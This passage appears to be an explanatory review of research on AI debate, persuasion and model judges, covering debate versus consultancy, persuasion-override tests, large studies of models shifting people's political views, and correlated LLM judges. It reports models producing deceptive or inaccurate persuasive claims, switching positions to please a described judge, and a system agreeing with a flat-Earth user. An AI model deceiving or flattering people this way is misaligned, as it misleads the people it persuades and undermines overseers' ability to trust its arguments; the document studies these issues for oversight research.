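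A *quality rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring the argument itself. Touché, a competition for systems that argue, used four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice as its rubric. Roughly, they require a reply to give the right amount of information (Quantity), to be true and supported (Quality), to be relevant (Relation) and to be clear (Manner). A system's replies can do well on one criterion and badly on another. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* reports that the organisers' annotators found that 95% of GPT-4.1's replies satisfied Quantity but only 17% satisfied Quality.

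### When persuasive debaters helped the judge

In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested whether making debaters more persuasive helps or hurts their judges. The debaters read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and argued over a question about it with one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The judge saw their arguments and quotations from the story, but not the story itself. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, where a single model defended the wrong answer half the time, and with judges who had no help.

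| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of an argument. A second model, which hadn't read the story, then picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Some debaters also revised their arguments after criticism. These methods produced 20 debaters built on four models, which competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

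Each model had a higher Elo rating when it defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Khan and colleagues then had copies of the same debater argue against each other on new questions. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debater was more persuasive. This is the opposite of what happens with A and B, and it supports the idea that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

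In consultancy, by contrast, judges accepted more answers as consultants became more persuasive, including wrong ones, and accuracy fell. Part of the reason is that half of the assigned answers were wrong, so a consultant who always won would leave the judge right exactly half the time. In a debate only one side can win, so both sides can become more persuasive without pushing the judge's accuracy towards 50%. Khan and colleagues also suggest that models trained to be honest argue badly for wrong answers at first, and that selecting their most persuasive arguments turns up deceptive ones.

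The debate result depended heavily on the verified quotations. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotation tool, and it was highest when debaters could submit only quotations and no arguments. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right.

The models' honesty may also have inflated the advantage of truth. Debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this by rewriting the instructions and choosing plausible wrong answers, but may not have eliminated it. A model more willing to lie might show a smaller advantage. But when human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common cause was a weak case from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had picked poor quotations, so better debaters might have raised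 accuracy further.

### When only the false side tries to persuade

Both sides tried to win in Khan and colleagues' debates, but *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) gives that goal only to the side defending a false answer. Its questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One agent receives the correct answer and explains it neutrally, while another receives a wrong answer and defends it forcefully, without expressing doubt. In one example, the second agent insists that sharks can't get cancer because they have a unique immune system. The agents can't reply to each other, and a third copy of the same model picks the answer it thinks is correct.

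The *persuasion override rate* is the share of questions on which the judge picks the wrong answer. The confidence-weighted version gives more weight to errors that the judge was sure about:

confidence-weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong choices / total confidence in all choices

Suppose a judge answers four questions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and gets one wrong. The plain override rate is 25% whichever answer is wrong. The weighted rate is 35% (0.9 / 2.6) if the wrong answer had a confidence of 0.9, and 12% (0.3 / 2.6) if it had a confidence of 0.3. The weighted rate exceeds the plain rate whenever the judge is, on average, more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

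The confidence figure is the judge's rating of its own certainty, out of 5, multiplied by the researchers' calculation of how strongly the model's internal probabilities favour one answer over the other. A self-rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74.

The paper tests five small open models and reports that even these could persuade their judges to be confident in wrong answers. Most of the judges were more easily misled on ordinary questions than on questions designed to trick them.

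The experiment doesn't contradict the results from 2024, because it varies style and truth together. It always states the false answer forcefully and the true one neutrally, so a wrong verdict could be due to the style or to the misconception itself, which the judge may have accepted before reading anything. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need to record the judge's answer before the debate and test all four combinations of true or false answers with forceful or neutral language. The experiment does show that a judge can go wrong when a persuasive falsehood faces a correct answer that nobody is arguing for.

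### How models persuade people

To measure how far models can move people's political opinions, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers measured the effect as:

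persuasive effect = average final rating after a persuasive conversation − average final rating in the control group

They adjusted for the participants' first ratings to make the estimate more precise.

The models followed one of eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive was to supply many facts and pieces of evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this strategy, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly. A model with web search checked the claims, and its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

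The false claims look more like a by-product of trying to supply as many claims as possible than the cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people's views 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

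The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models' factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Persuasiveness was again a poor indicator of accuracy. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much of what it said was false.

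These conversations resemble consultancy, because no opponent challenged the persuader. The findings therefore fit the consultancy results of Khan and colleagues and of Rahman and colleagues. An opponent might have exposed some of the false claims, but neither of Hackenburg's studies tested this.

### Debaters who argue against their own view

On value questions, an evaluator can't calculate the advantage of truth without first deciding which answer is true. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) replace truth with belief. They point out that lying means defending something you think is false, whether or not it is. They asked whether models argue better for positions they already hold.

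The researchers began with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction and has to decide whether to keep working on it. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, taking a side in at most 50 words. The researchers treated each model's most frequent answer as its prior belief. They then rephrased the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145.

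These answers can only loosely be called beliefs, and the researchers describe their method as relatively weak. But they found a stable tendency to give the same answer, which is enough to compare debates in which a model argues for its usual answer with debates in which it argues against it.

Before some of the debates, a model read a description of the judge and could then choose which side to defend. The researchers wrote each description, or *persona*, to clash with the model's belief. For instance, if a model put duty above retribution, they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never played this part and was told to be objective, so the debaters were trying to please a fictional judge.

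Carro and colleagues report four main findings:

1. Models often abandoned their own position for one that suited the persona. They rarely did so when the researchers didn't describe the judge.
2. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the one who spoke second.
3. All four models won more often when they argued for their own beliefs.
4. GPT-5-chat, which compared individual arguments by the same model, generally rated those against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

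The third finding looks like a version of the advantage of truth for questions without an answer key, and the researchers take it as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own opinion could produce the same result. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge assessed each question 24 times, with different debaters, both assignments of sides and both orders of presentation. On average, it chose the same answer to a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, compared with about 58% for a judge that tossed a coin.

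The researchers infer that the judge's prior opinions mattered a great deal, though some answers may also be easier to defend. If the judge and the debaters hold similar opinions, as is likely for models with similar training, a debater that argues for its own belief will often be telling the judge what the judge already thinks. Radharapu and colleagues found a similar dependence on the judge when they counted ties.

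The remedy is to ask the judge for its answer before the debate, then analyse debates in which it began on the debater's side separately from those in which it began on the other side. If models still argued better for their own beliefs when the judge initially disagreed with them, the finding would be much more convincing, though it still wouldn't show that those beliefs were right.

The fourth finding is harder to explain. The researchers note that lying takes people more effort and can produce more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this carries over to models. Perhaps the positions the models rejected were less obvious and needed more explanation. Many questions have an answer most people would accept quickly, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. Whatever the cause, the arguments that scored better on the rubric came from the side that lost more debates, so an evaluator who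 judged argument quality by win rate would have ranked the two sides in the wrong order.

### Speaking order and length

The second speaker's advantage is large enough to distort a comparison between models. Each pair of models held 290 turn-by-turn debates. If the order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145, and the number would usually fall between 128 and 162. In every pairing except o3 against Gemini, the second speaker won far more. It could respond to the first speaker's latest argument, and it had the last word.

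Having both debaters write each round at the same time removes this advantage, but a judge can still be biased toward whichever argument it reads first, so Khan and colleagues also swapped the order for their model judges. Recording the judge's confidence would not have been enough, because GPT-4-Turbo sometimes assigned more than 98% confidence to a verdict that it reversed when the answers were swapped.

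Length has a similar effect on model judges. Khan and colleagues ran a small tournament in which debaters had targets of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the longer arguments earned higher Elo ratings. Some of their early improvements had also made the arguments longer, so they couldn't tell whether the arguments had become better. They set strict length limits for the main experiments and rejected arguments outside them.

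In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, judges made the fewest confident mistakes when both sides could write about 90 to 120 words. Very short answers may have left out detail the judge needed, while longer ones gave the false side more room for rhetoric. Beyond 120 words, results differed between models, so the best limit for one judge may not suit another.

A length limit also removes information. In the comparison with human debaters, the models lost their advantage when they had to write less, but they also made about a third as many factual claims. The number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words was. An evaluator should therefore count claims as well as words, and run some debates without a limit to see how much information it removes.

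### Opinions that can't move, and opinions that don't last

People who already agree with a statement have little room to agree more. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models beat human persuaders by 8.7 points among participants who began fairly opposed to the position and by 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable. The researchers think this lack of room may explain part of the difference. If one debater met mostly opponents of meat-eating and another met mostly its defenders, the average shifts they produced would not be comparable.

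Random assignment prevents this, and so does choosing issues on which opinion isn't already lopsided. Hackenburg and colleagues did the latter for the first issues in their 2025 study, picking positions with moderate public support. An evaluator can also report the shift as a share of the distance left to move. On a 100-point scale, a rise from 90 to 95 covers half of that distance, while a rise from 50 to 60 covers only a fifth. But this calculation can exaggerate tiny movements near the end of the scale, so it is best to report the raw shift as well.

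Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and change their answers to be helpful. A control group doesn't fully solve this problem, because people who chat about a neutral topic get no hint of which answer the researcher might want. Asking again in a separate survey much later makes the hint less obvious. Researchers can also check what people do with their own money. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

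Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as people saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. This is reasonable, but it covers only the part of the effect that lasted, and most of it didn't. They contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations:

| | Effect straight after | Effect 5–10 months later |
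|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero, as was the effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

The effects of persuasion can fade, so a study that measures opinions only once, straight after a debate, can make persuasion look much more important than it is. How long an effect must last to matter depends on when people act on their opinions. An effect that fades in a month could still decide a vote held the day after the debate. Fading also doesn't show that the original change of opinion was a mistake, since people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

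### Judges that agree because they are related

An evaluator who distrusts a single judge might ask several models and check whether they agree. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (August 2026) tests this approach on 4,000 debate replies from eight systems. Six commercial models had scored each reply on the four maxims, and the competition's organisers had their own annotations.

Models from the same company agreed especially strongly. Scores from two Claude models correlated at 0.84 on average, and scores from two GPT models at 0.77. Good judgement doesn't seem to explain this agreement for the Quality maxim, where all six models matched the official annotations less well than a baseline that apparently approved every reply. The models' F1 scores, which penalise both approving bad replies and rejecting good ones, were between 0.21 and 0.29, and the baseline's was 0.38.

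In one example, a simulated user argued that the Earth isn't flat, and the system was supposed to argue back. Instead, it agreed, in a fluent reply about ships' navigation and the stars visible from each hemisphere. All six models passed the reply on all four maxims, while the annotators failed it on all four because it took the user's side.

The analysis also includes a statistical correction that gives related judges less weight. This brought the estimates of the judges' accuracy slightly closer to their official scores, with the correlation for Quality rising from 0.22 to 0.29. Adding a group of much smaller Llama judges changed the ranking of the systems more, because these judges agreed less with the others, but that doesn't make them better judges. The correction only reduces the weight of repeated opinions, so it can't make up for knowledge that all the judges lack.

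Choosing judges from different companies helps a little, but having people annotate a sample of the arguments and splitting a vague criterion into parts helps more. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* suggests separate scores for factual accuracy, support from evidence, valid reasoning and usefulness to the debate. With separate scores, a judge could correctly have given the flat-Earth reply full marks for accuracy, and the problem would have shown up under usefulness.

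### Why a shift isn't an improvement

Suppose a group of people rate "It is wrong to eat meat" at 40 out of 100, talk to a model that argues for the statement, and end at 52. A similar group talks to a model that argues against it and ends at 28. Both models moved opinion by 12 points, but in opposite directions, so the size of a shift doesn't show whether it is an improvement. To call either shift an improvement, the evaluator has to say which direction is better, and that takes a reference or a moral argument. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't face this problem in 2025 because they only wanted to measure persuasion. Their models argued for both left-leaning and right-leaning policies, and they counted shifts in either case towards persuasion.

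Khan and colleagues' link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges doesn't show that the position that wins most debates is probably right. They could discover the link only because they had an answer key, and they found it in debates with quotations that the judge could trust. On a new subject without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the debaters are like theirs or like A and B. Debater A wins 72.5% of its debates on average, the same rate as a debater that wins 72.5% of the time whether it is right or wrong. But the judge would be right 62.5% of the time in A's debates and only half the time in the other debater's.

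When a statement mixes fact and value, the evaluator can still score the factual part separately. For example, if people changed their overall rating of a minimum-wage rise because of a false claim about jobs, the evaluator can correct the claim and see whether the rating moves back.

For the part that depends on values, the evaluator can report the size, direction and duration of the shift. Letting an equally skilled opponent reply is also worthwhile, because a shift that then disappears probably depended on the first debater having no opposition. If the shift survives the reply, the argument has passed a harder test, though the debaters and their audience might still share the same prejudice.
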